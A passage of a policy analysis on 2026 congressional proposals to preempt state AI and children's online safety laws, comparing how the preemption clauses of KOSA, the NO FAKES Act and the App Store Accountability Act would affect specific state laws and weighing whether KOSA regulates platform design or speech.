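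A second worry was that Congress would replace good state laws with a weak federal one. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general from both parties opposed the House's KIDS Act for this reason. They wrote in a letter that the bill would preempt conflicting state laws on subjects from online obscenity to AI chatbots while expressly disavowing a duty of care (Office of the Hawaii Attorney General, 2026). According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, they wanted Congress to pass the Senate's bill instead.

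The letter therefore doesn't clearly show how they would have viewed the June package, which would have given them the Senate's KOSA together with preemption. They called the House bill's sweeping preemption "independently alarming", which suggests that a stronger bill would not have removed the objection. But they were writing about the May text of a different bill, before the House committee revised it.

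Supporters of state laws argue, third, that states need to be free to respond to harms nobody has identified yet. On 16 June, a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they warned that the House draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation." In November 2025, 36 attorneys general had similarly told Congress that states needed flexibility as the risks changed, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption*.

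Companion chatbots, which few states regulated before 2026, illustrate their concern. Suppose Congress had enacted KOSA in 2024 with a clause barring states from legislating on children's online safety. A court might well have held that the clause covered the chatbot laws states have passed since. Children in those states would then have had to wait for Congress, which had not passed a chatbot law by June 2026. A federal ceiling requires Congress either to foresee new problems or to legislate promptly when they arise, and its record on KOSA gives little reason to expect prompt action.

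Supporters of preemption offered a partial answer by proposing to make it temporary. In January, a coalition of free-market groups asked Congress for preemption for "a limited period" while it developed a lasting framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Blackburn's package had no known time limit.

### Whether California would govern everyone

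The strongest reply to all this is a version of the White House's interstate argument. California's rules can govern products that companies sell nationwide, so people in Florida live with decisions made by politicians they cannot vote out. When DeSantis proposed his AI bill, R Street accused him of letting California Governor Gavin Newsom and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani "run America's AI marketplace", according to Gizmodo's *Ron DeSantis Proposes AI Bill of Rights*.

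DeSantis told an audience that he did not want California's "woke" policies either, but "that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights", Orlando Weekly reported. He added that technology companies already leaned that way and did not need California to tell them. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to strike down Florida's laws in order to reach California's, but it does not answer R Street's point. If a California rule changes how a company trains a model, the Florida legislature cannot change it back for Floridians.

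R Street's point is much stronger for frontier models than for children's use of chatbots. Connecticut now bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage the child's use. A company can apply that rule to users in Connecticut without applying it to users in Florida. It may decide that a single strict version is cheaper, but Connecticut's rule would then spread by the company's choice. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are also not the large liberal states that R Street was worried about.

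Supporters of a federal floor have to concede that it would let California set stricter rules, so the largest states would keep their influence over products that companies cannot easily vary from state to state. Neither DeSantis nor the attorneys general said much about this drawback.

### Preemption no wider than the protection

The conservative child safety groups were more flexible and did not object to preemption as such. According to *White House's new push to block state AI laws*, one of their advocates told Politico anonymously that preemption was "a normal part of our constitutional order", but that trading child safety bills for anything broader than child safety was not normal.

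Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption always had to be "scoped to" the federal protections in the same bill, and that his group would oppose any bill that preempted "far more than what you protect". Under that condition, Congress could displace a state law only on a subject where it supplied a protection of its own. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Politico that the groups would support the proposal only if Congress replaced the state laws with strong federal rules on the same topics.

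This explains why the advocates asked at once for the GUARD Act, since the White House's five points reportedly displaced state versions of it without supplying a federal one. Connecticut's chatbot law makes a useful test:

| Version of the package | Effect on Connecticut's law | Does it satisfy Cochrane's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The White House's five points | The law falls, and no federal chatbot rule takes its place | No |
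| The plan Blackburn's office described | The law survives, if courts treat chatbots as a separate subject from KOSA | Yes |
| The five points plus the GUARD Act | The law falls, and a federal ban on AI companions for minors takes its place | Yes, on this subject |

In the first case, a 15-year-old in Connecticut would lose a protection and get nothing specific to chatbots in return. Supporters of the package might have argued that KOSA's duty of care would cover some chatbots, but a general duty that might not apply is a poor substitute for a state rule that covers them. In the third case, the child would arguably be better protected than before, because the GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions, whereas Connecticut allows it with safeguards.

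The rule is harder to apply than the table suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as one subject. Levy notes that many states also want companies to protect the privacy of what people tell chatbots. If Congress treated "chatbots" as the subject and passed the GUARD Act without a matching privacy rule, the package would look like a fair exchange but still remove a protection. Cochrane seems to have understood this, since he expected the wording of the preemption clause to "make or break the deal".

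Cochrane's rule, as he stated it, also limits only the breadth of preemption. Once Congress had acted on a subject, it could still shut the states out of that subject for good. The anonymous advocate who spoke to Politico worried about this, and did not want a trade that would "block some future action that we need on the state level". A federal floor would have solved the problem by letting states pass stricter laws. Under the subject-matter preemption that Blackburn's office described, the groups would have had to rely on Congress to get the federal rule right the first time.

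Still, Cochrane and Blackburn's office both said that preemption should cover only the subjects of the federal package. Mitchell reported that child safety groups largely trusted Blackburn but distrusted the White House faction that wanted broader preemption. By 24 June, Axios was describing the advocacy groups more generally as uncomfortable with preempting state laws.

### The parents who were left out

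Parents who had lost children were among the best-known campaigners for online safety laws, and some felt the White House had ignored them. One mother, whose child had died by suicide after using social media, told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had left such parents out of its conversations. She wanted a strong bill that did not "strap the hands of the states".

The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, made the same complaint on 23 June. Citing the news outlet Punchbowl, it said that surviving parents appeared to be "locked out of negotiations", and it asked whether Blackburn was bargaining away core parts of KOSA. The group had no evidence that she was, and she defended the duty of care in public statements that week, but the parents could not check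 because they had no text to read.

They also had a stake in lawsuits under state law. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after exchanging hundreds of messages with chatbots on Character.AI, sued the company and campaigned for DeSantis's AI bill, which she said would save lives. Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025) reported that Character.AI had since stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Few states had a companion chatbot law at the time, so lawsuits and publicity probably had more to do with that change than legislation did. For a parent in Garcia's position, a preemption clause that blocked lawsuits could do more harm than one that voided a chatbot law. Meta's proposed immunity clause would have blocked them, which is why news of it caused such alarm, even though Blackburn's office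 rejected it.

### Democrats and the privacy groups

EPIC had contested federal preemption at every stage since the December 2025 executive order. Its executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and in July the group told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency had no such authority either. These statements, collected by Broadband Breakfast, are persuasive about executive orders and agency policy statements, but they do not apply to the June package, because Congress can preempt state law. To oppose a statute, EPIC would have had to argue that the federal protections were too weak. It had already made that criticism of the White House's March framework, which it called "light on protection".

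The Senate's KOSA put Democrats in Congress in an awkward position because one of them, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, was its co-author. On the press call before the House vote, Blumenthal said that preemption "should not be a part of it, period", and that senators had to stop the White House from "forming an alliance with big tech", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Maria Cantwell of Washington said there was no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy".

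Blumenthal's statement was presumably an objection to a federal ceiling, and to the immunity from lawsuits that critics saw in the House bill. Taken literally, it would also rule out the federal floor in the KOSA section of Blackburn's March draft. He and Blackburn issued their joint statement on 29 June, so the talks had not ended their partnership.

Democrats disagreed about what counted as harmful preemption. Cantwell said the House bill's clause would have prevented the landmark social media cases in California. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who had negotiated that bill, told Axios that the clause was written to let states pass stronger laws, including a duty of care. Their disagreement over a published text suggests that the White House's clause, which nobody had yet seen, could be disputed too.

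Lori Trahan's criticism was different because she supported some preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Massachusetts were attacking her over the Great American AI Act. She told Politico that everything she had heard about Blackburn's effort "has sounded partisan to me", and that she did not think it could pass. Trahan had a rival proposal to promote, but her reaction was still a bad sign for the White House because she was one of the few Democrats who might have been open to a deal.

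By November she had moved closer to the states' defenders. Broadband Breakfast reports that her summary of a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Courts or regulators would still have to decide which laws those were. A state might require fewer audits than Congress but publish more of the results. It is not obvious whether that law would be more protective.

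## Which state AI laws the package would have overridden

In June 2026, nobody outside the negotiations could list the state laws at risk, because the package's AI preemption clause was secret. But the bills in the package were public, and each had its own preemption clause. Comparing those clauses with state laws narrows the possibilities considerably. State laws on app stores were the most exposed. State safety laws for the most advanced AI models would have survived both the plan that Blackburn's office described and the wider one that White House officials reportedly put to advocates.

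### Three versions of the preemption

- *Subject-matter preemption* is the version Blackburn's office described. States could not legislate "on the same subject matter addressed in the package", which meant minors on online platforms, digital replicas and age verification.
- *The White House's five points* are the version that Mitchell's sources described. Congress would displace state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, all state protections for minors on social media, and state versions of the GUARD Act, the federal chatbot bill.
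- *A broad AI override* is the version that Politico reported as an open possibility in *White House's new push to block state AI laws*. The White House might still try to block "a wide swath of state AI rules". Nobody described a clause, so the best guide is the March framework, in which the administration asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or unduly burdening the use of AI.

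The last two of these cover different subjects, so they don't fit on a scale from narrow to broad. The five points mainly concern children, whereas a broad override would concern AI. The five points would cover Florida's restrictions on teenagers' social media accounts, which would probably survive an AI override. An AI override would cover California's frontier safety law, which would probably survive an override limited to the five points. The White House could also have asked for both, which would have put nearly every law discussed below at risk.

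### The preemption clauses in the three bills

The bills in the package are the best evidence of what subject-matter preemption might have meant in practice, and their clauses differ greatly.

KOSA has the mildest preemption clause. The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), the text Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced, would preempt a state law "only to the extent that" it conflicts with the act, and would let states give minors greater protection. The House put a similar clause in its KIDS Act, and the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* gives two examples: the act would probably override a state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting any user's spending, but a state could probably enforce a law that gave parents more control over their children's accounts than federal law requires.

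In February 2026, 40 state attorneys general endorsed the Senate bill, which set a floor, and opposed the House's KOSA because of its "expansive preemption clause", according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. The Senate Commerce Committee amended the Senate bill in August. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) does not mention preemption in its partial list of differences between the amended bill and the KIDS Act, which is weak evidence that the floor remained.

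The current version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June 2026, would preempt state rights to sue over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness in expressive works such as songs and films. But people could still sue under any state digital-replica law that existed on 2 January 2025. States could also keep making laws about sexually explicit or election-related replicas, with no cutoff date.

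*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it similarly. These descriptions are mostly right but slightly too broad. Besides the exceptions for sexual and election-related replicas, the clause covers only rights to sue over expressive works, so a state could arguably still pass a new law against using a singer's cloned voice to sell cars.

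The App Store Accountability Act has by far the broadest preemption clause. The text published by the U.S. Congress bars states from keeping or enforcing any law "related to the provisions of this Act", except contract and tort law. American Action Forum's *The App Store Accountability Act and Age Verification Mandates* concludes that the bill would preempt the similar laws that states had begun to pass.

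Lee's bill would certainly do that, but its phrase "related to" could cover much more. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services prevented states from policing even fare advertisements under their consumer protection laws. Three years later, in a case about employee benefits, the Court declined to take similar words to their logical limit, because almost anything can be related to anything else, and let New York keep a surcharge on hospital bills. A court interpreting Lee's bill could follow either precedent.

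| Bill | State laws displaced | State laws spared | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate KOSA | Those that conflict with the act | Those that give minors greater protection | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act | Rights to sue over digital replicas in expressive works | Rights that existed on 2 January 2025; laws on sexual and election replicas | Only on sexual and election replicas, and outside expressive works |
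| App Store Accountability Act | All those "related to" the act's provisions | Contract and tort law | No |

The description from Blackburn's office fits the app store bill well, the NO FAKES Act in part, and KOSA hardly at all. The office may have been using "same subject matter" as loose shorthand for the three clauses, or the negotiators may have been writing a new clause for the whole package, which would have replaced KOSA's floor with a ban.

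Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a reason to doubt that the package was meant to include one flat ban. The act covers imitations of people's voices, as does the NO FAKES Act, so a literal ban on state laws about the package's subjects would have voided the ELVIS Act. Blackburn had opposed the 2025 moratorium partly to protect that law, and she seems unlikely to have given it up a year later, while running for governor of Tennessee. She probably meant to keep the NO FAKES Act's exception for older laws, and if she kept that bill's own clause, she may have kept KOSA's too. But a package-wide ban with an exception for existing replica laws would also have saved the ELVIS Act, so we can't infer from this what would have happened to child safety laws.

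### Ten state laws

The ten laws in the table below cover the main types of state law in the dispute. They include laws from Utah, New York, Texas, California and Florida, which The Washington Times (2026) names as states with their own online protections for minors. The table gives dates because some of these laws were still in litigation.

| Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
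| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | Similar plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Companies disclose AI's role in important decisions and let people correct the data | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 (employment) | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use it | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
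| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Companies adopt a suicide prevention protocol; extra safeguards for users they know are minors | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act (voice and likeness) | No unauthorized imitation of a person's voice; liability for tools made mainly for that purpose | Took effect 1 July 2024 |
| Utah App Store Accountability Act | App stores verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | Signed in March 2025 |
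| Texas App Store Accountability Act | Much the same as Utah's | A federal judge blocked it in December 2025; Texas appealed |
| Florida HB 3 (social media) | No accounts for children under 14 on certain platforms; parental consent at 14 and 15 | An appeals court let Florida enforce it in November 2025 while the case continued |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act (social media) | No personalized feeds for users under 18 without a parent's consent | Passed in 2024; takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |

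AI Law Tracker confirms the dates for the RAISE Act and the Illinois employment law.

Colorado never implemented its 2024 AI act. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, but xAI had sued over the old act. Officials were preparing to enforce the new one and held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October.

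At that hearing the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that this promise would not bind it later. In November, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance deadline.

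The next table shows how each of the three versions of the preemption would have affected each law. The last column covers an AI override by itself. If Congress had passed an override together with the three bills, the bills' own clauses would have applied as well.

| Law | Subject-matter preemption | The White House's five points | Broad AI override |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Survives | Survives | Falls |
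| New York RAISE Act | Survives | Survives | Falls |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Survives | Survives | Probably falls |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Survives | Survives | Unclear |
| California SB 243 | Probably survives | Rules for minors probably fall | Unclear |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Survives if the NO FAKES Act's exception stays | Survives | Probably survives |
| Utah and Texas app store laws | Fall | Fall, through the federal bill's own clause | Survive |
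| Florida HB 3 | Survives if KOSA's floor stays; its age checks are at risk either way | Falls | Probably survives |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Survives if KOSA's floor stays; its age checks are at risk either way | Falls | Unclear |

### App stores

The Utah and Texas laws are the easiest to judge. Lee's bill would require app stores to do nearly the same things, and its preemption clause would not allow a state version. The Daily Signal's account of the five points mentions only state laws "conflicting with" the app store bill, and that wording alone would have spared much of what Utah and Texas require. But the bill was in the same package, so its broader clause would have overridden both laws unless the negotiators rewrote it.

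Even if a federal law set the same requirements as these state laws, families could lose the right to sue. Utah's law, as passed in 2025, lets them sue over violations, whereas Congress would leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The exception for contract and tort law might not protect a right to sue that Utah created by statute.

The federal bill would also prevent states from trying different designs, including one recommended for Virginia. A study of a proposed Virginia app store law, in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026), recommends requiring a parent's consent only for apps that involve purchases or are rated for users older than the child. A 14-year-old could then download a free weather app without a parent's consent. This would address much of Loesel's criticism that Lee's bill treats weather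 apps and gambling apps alike.

### Children's accounts and feeds

Whether the package would have overridden the Florida and New York social media laws depends mostly on whether it kept KOSA's clause allowing states to protect minors more than KOSA does. KOSA, as introduced, would require platforms to give users an easy way to switch from a personalized feed to one that does not draw on data about them. New York's law turns the personalized feed off for anyone under 18 unless a parent agrees to it. Because both laws deal with the same subject, a literal ban on state laws about that subject would void New York's. KOSA's clause would let the state keep its law because it protects minors more.

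Different age limits complicate this further. KOSA defines a minor as someone under 17, while New York's law covers everyone under 18. If Congress preempted state laws on minors' feeds, a platform would argue that Congress had dealt with the subject and chosen to stop at 16. New York could reply that Congress had made no rule for 17-year-olds, so the state was free to protect them. The description from Blackburn's office does not help decide between these arguments.

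Florida's law would be harder to defend than New York's, even under KOSA's floor. It bars children under 14 from certain platforms, whereas KOSA is designed to make minors' accounts safer. A platform could argue, as Honda did about airbags, that Florida was obstructing the method Congress had chosen. Florida would cite the sentence allowing states to give minors greater protection. That is a strong answer, but it might not succeed, because the auto safety law in the Honda case also had a savings clause, which preserved lawsuits under state law, and the Supreme Court still found a conflict.

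The app store bill could also override parts of both state laws, because platforms must find out users' ages to apply either one, and those checks may be "related to" a federal law on age verification. But the bill would let an app developer request age data from an app store "to comply with an applicable law or regulation", which suggests that its drafters expected other laws, perhaps including state ones, to keep requiring companies to treat minors differently. A court might therefore keep Florida's rule on who can have an account but strike down its rule on how platforms must check users' ages.

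Under the five points none of this would matter, because both laws would fall whatever KOSA's own clause allowed.

An AI override would raise a different problem, because a personalized feed may count as AI. In a 2020 law, Congress defined artificial intelligence to include machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which would describe a feed that picks the next video for a teenager. If Congress used the same definition in a broad override, New York's law might be overridden as a regulation of AI, although few of the people who voted for it would have called it an AI law. Florida's rule is less likely to be overridden because it regulates who can hold an account, but it defines the platforms it covers partly by their use of such algorithms.

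### Chatbots

California's SB 243 would probably survive subject-matter preemption, because the package had no chatbot bill in June. But KOSA covers online video games, video streaming services, "messaging applications" and online platforms that mainly provide a forum for user content, and its list of definitions does not explain "messaging applications". People send messages to a companion chatbot, so a company trying to escape SB 243 could argue that its product was a messaging application and that Congress had already dealt with the subject. That argument seems strained when no other person receives the messages. It would be stronger for a chatbot built into Instagram, since Instagram is a covered platform whatever features it has.

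The Senate Commerce Committee treated chatbots as a separate subject from KOSA. On 5 August its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* recorded votes for KOSA and, separately, for a CHATBOT Act, a Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys. Senators would have had less reason to advance the other bills if they had thought KOSA already covered children's use of chatbots. The votes came after the June talks, so they are only indirect evidence of what Blackburn's clause would have meant, but they would have helped California in court.

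If state chatbot laws had survived, the app store bill might have strengthened them. Some of SB 243's safeguards apply only to users a company knows are minors. For example, the company must remind these users every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Under the federal bill, a signal from the app store would count as actual knowledge of a user's age category. A chatbot company that received such a signal about a 15-year-old could no longer claim to California that it did not know the user was a minor.

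The five points would have been much worse for SB 243. Mitchell's sources mentioned "state GUARD Acts", which probably meant state chatbot laws for minors in general, because the officials were presenting a plan to displace child safety laws broadly. The phrase could also mean only state laws that ban minors from using AI companions, as the federal bill does. That would exclude SB 243, which allows minors to use them with safeguards. Even under the broader reading, parts of SB 243 might remain. Its suicide prevention protocol protects adults as well as children, so a court might void the rules written for minors but leave the protocol in force for adults, a strange result given that minors are the law's most vulnerable users.

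The effect a broad AI override would have had is hardest to determine for SB 243, because the March framework left unclear whether states could keep child safety laws written specifically for AI. Steptoe reads the framework as preserving child safety laws in general. The same uncertainty applies to Colorado's new chatbot law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act, for which the state was still writing rules in October.

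### Voices and likenesses

The ELVIS Act was safe as long as the NO FAKES Act's clause stayed intact, because it was in force six months before the clause's cutoff of 2 January 2025. The federal bill would also spare older state rules on products that can produce replicas. This would protect the ELVIS Act's coverage of people who distribute voice-cloning tools, as well as those who use them. The cutoff may have been chosen with California in mind, since one of that state's laws on digital replicas of dead performers took effect a day earlier.

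The bill would spare "causes of action" that existed in January 2025. If Tennessee amended the ELVIS Act in 2028 to double the damages or cover a new kind of imitation, a court would have to decide whether the amended right to sue was still the same one. A state might prefer to leave an outdated law alone rather than face that question. States that had no replica law by the cutoff would be worse off, because they could not copy Tennessee's for songs or films.

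A federal override of state AI laws would probably spare most of the ELVIS Act too, since the act protects a person's voice against imitation by any method. Its rule on tools is more clearly aimed at AI and would be easier to challenge.

### Automated decisions

None of the bills in the June package, including KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the app store bill, dealt with loans, jobs or housing. Neither of the narrower versions would therefore have affected the Colorado or Illinois law. Under Colorado's law, for example, a bank that uses AI to refuse someone a loan must show the applicant all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

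Under a broad override, both states would try to use the exception for generally applicable laws. Colorado's law is part of the state's Consumer Protection Act, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, and the Illinois law amends the state's Human Rights Act. But a law's place in the state code should not matter much. Colorado's law regulates automated technology, since its duties exist only when a company uses that technology. Illinois has a better argument because its ban on discriminatory effects resembles rules that already apply to employers who do not use AI. A court might therefore keep the ban and strike down the separate duty to tell workers about AI. Either way, the framework would let states enforce ordinary discrimination law against AI users.

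### Frontier safety laws and the value of the trade

California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws to prevent disasters. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) gives the examples of a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack. None of the bills in the June package addressed such disasters, and adding the GUARD Act would not have changed that. To escape California's SB 53 under subject-matter preemption, a developer would have had to persuade a court that the package's subject was AI in general, but Blackburn's spokesperson had denied that it was.

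Ordinary conflict preemption would not have helped developers either, because a company can both publish a plan for preventing a chemical attack and verify a teenager's age.

This made the trade a poor one for a company that mainly builds AI models and sells access to them. Under Blackburn's plan, it would still have had to follow the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as separate rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California. Those two sets of rules take effect on the same day and have what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds", a good example of the inconsistency the White House complained about.

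The company would also have had new federal duties. Anyone who offers a chatbot through an app store is an app developer under Lee's bill, and would have to check each user's age category through the store and confirm that minors had a parent's consent. In return, the company would get one set of app store rules instead of several, and protection from some future state laws on digital replicas. That protection could be useful to a business that generates music or video, but is of little use to one that mainly sells coding tools.

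The five points would have added relief from state chatbot laws, benefiting companies with companion products. But even that version offered nothing on frontier safety, and most of its relief would have gone to social media platforms.

Relief from the frontier laws might not have been worth large concessions anyway. The existing laws overlap heavily, and Anthropic, one of the developers they regulate, endorsed SB 53 before California enacted it. Developers worried more about what states might pass next. Subject-matter preemption would have done almost nothing about that either, because every state could still have written a frontier law stricter than California's.

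A developer that wanted to be rid of state laws on frontier AI had to look to other bills, with stricter terms. The three-year House draft included federal audits and incident reports. By September, Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that they wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Both drafts tied preemption of state frontier AI rules to federal regulation of frontier AI rather than to child safety laws.

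## Whether the Kids Online Safety Act regulates design or speech

KOSA would not have addressed frontier AI, but it had more support in the Senate than anything else in the package. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mike Lee, who wrote the app store bill, voted no. The House never took up the 2024 bill.

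KOSA's supporters say it regulates how platforms work, while its critics say it would make platforms suppress lawful speech. Each side is right about part of the bill. A platform can remove infinite scrolling without considering what anyone has posted, but it would have a much harder time reducing eating disorders among teenagers without considering what they read.

### What the Senate bill would require

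The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of KOSA on 5 August 2026. Its main requirements match those in the U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025*, published in May 2025. The details below come from that earlier text, and the amendment may have changed some of the wording.

The bill applies to online video games, messaging applications, video streaming services and platforms built around users' posts, such as social media. It covers them only if people under 17 use them or are reasonably likely to. It exempts nonprofit organizations, schools, libraries, email and most news sites.

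These platforms would have a duty to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". A *design feature* is anything that encourages minors to use a platform more often, for longer or more actively. The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, badges, filters that alter a person's appearance, and recommendations based on personal data. The platform would have to use that care to prevent and mitigate these harms to minors:

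- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose the symptoms and they are related to compulsive use
- patterns of compulsive use, meaning persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects sleep, learning, social life or another major activity
- physical violence or online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity
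- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty applies only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. If a 15-year-old became depressed after a death in the family, for example, the platform would not be responsible just because the teenager used it every day.

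A separate section on settings would require platforms to let users they know are minors limit who can contact them, restrict the sharing of their location, and switch from personalized recommendations to a chronological feed. Platforms would also have to limit features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay by default. Each safeguard would start at the most protective level the platform offers, unless a parent chose otherwise. Parents could limit a minor's purchases and time on the platform, but could change privacy settings only for a child under 13. The section would not require platforms to show parents a minor's messages or search history.

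The FTC could enforce all of these rules. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits, but only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, the most disputed part of the bill. The bill creates no right for families to sue.

The bill would not require platforms to verify ages or collect new age data. A platform "knows" that a user is a minor if it has actual knowledge or if the circumstances fairly imply it. This definition matters mainly for the settings, because the duty of care does not depend on knowing any particular user's age. A platform could respond to the duty by changing a feature for everyone. The Congressional Research Service expects some companies to do so and others to check ages anyway.

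Two clauses are meant to protect speech. Platforms would not have to stop minors from "deliberately and independently searching for" content, or from finding resources on preventing the listed harms. No government body could enforce the duty of care based on the viewpoint of users' protected speech. The sponsors added the viewpoint clause when they reintroduced the bill in 2025, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

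### Where the two sides disagree

Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral" and has said it would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over speech, according to CT Mirror's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). On this view, KOSA lets regulators set requirements for how platforms are designed without controlling what people say on them.

Critics answer that some of the listed harms come from what people read and watch. In *Floor Speech*, Paul (2024) argued shortly before the Senate vote that a duty of care about mental health would inevitably stifle protected speech. Tech Policy Press' *Senate committee advances four bills aimed at protecting children online* quotes David Inserra of the Cato Institute, who similarly warned that the 2026 bill would expand the government's influence over online content. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances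 Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the committee that the bills before it used vague standards that threatened lawful speech.

Whether the act regulates design or speech depends mainly on whether a platform could meet the duty without treating posts differently because of their subject. One test is whether the platform would make the same change if the posts were about something else.

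### An infinite feed

Suppose a 14-year-old is still scrolling through short videos at one in the morning on a school night. The platform could end the feed after a certain number of videos, turn off autoplay or stop sending notifications at night. It would make the same changes whether the videos were about dieting or algebra. The harm, lost sleep, doesn't depend on the subject either, so supporters are right that the bill regulates design in this case.

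It is less clear whether regulating personalized recommendations regulates design or speech. If the platform turned personalization off for minors, or stopped optimizing recommendations for time spent, it would still be treating every subject alike. But if it kept personalization and ranked certain subjects lower, it would be making decisions about speech. KOSA would permit either response, and the platform would probably choose the second because personalization is central to how these companies make money.

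### A forum about eating disorders

Suppose teenagers discuss eating disorders in an online forum. Some describe their recovery, some ask for advice, and a few encourage each other to eat less.

KOSA exempts nonprofits, so it would not apply to the forum if a charity ran it. A company that ran it as a plain message board, with no notifications, badges or recommendations, would have few design features for the duty to cover. Teenagers could also still search for the forum on a large platform. So critics overstate the bill's reach if they claim it would require companies to delete such discussions.

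Their argument is stronger when a large platform recommends the forum. A platform might, for example, suggest it to a girl who has watched several dieting videos. That recommendation is a design feature, and eating disorders are on the list of harms. If she developed one, the FTC could argue that the platform should have foreseen it. The platform could avoid that risk by ending personalized recommendations for all minors, but it would be cheaper to stop recommending anything about eating disorders. An automated filter probably couldn't reliably distinguish a post about recovery from one that encourages starvation, so the platform might well exclude both.

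The viewpoint clause would not stop a platform from hiding every post about eating disorders, because the platform would be acting on its own. The clause also protects only viewpoints, and hiding every post treats all viewpoints on the subject alike. Under the clause on searching, teenagers who already knew what to look for could still find recovery posts, but fewer of the teenagers who didn't know would see them.

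Supporters could reply that nobody has a right to have a platform recommend their posts, and that a vulnerable teenager may be better off without the recommendation. Both points may be right, but they are arguments for reducing the reach of certain speech and do not show that the bill has nothing to do with speech.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have drawn a similar line in cases about state laws, though not a clear one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and ranks posts under its content standards. The justices left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

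Three state laws give a better idea of how KOSA might fare:

- California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required companies to assess and reduce the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement on hold, reasoning that it turned companies into censors for the state. A lower court blocked the whole law in March 2025, and California appealed.
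- A Texas law known as the SCOPE Act required platforms to keep minors from seeing material that promotes or glorifies eating disorders, suicide or drug abuse. A federal judge blocked this requirement in August 2024.
- California's law on addictive feeds requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalized feed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed rules. The judges thought that a feed might or might not be expressive, depending on how its algorithm worked, so the industry group NetChoice could not defeat the rules in every application at once. But they did block a rule that made platforms hide the number of likes on a post by default, because it singled out particular content.

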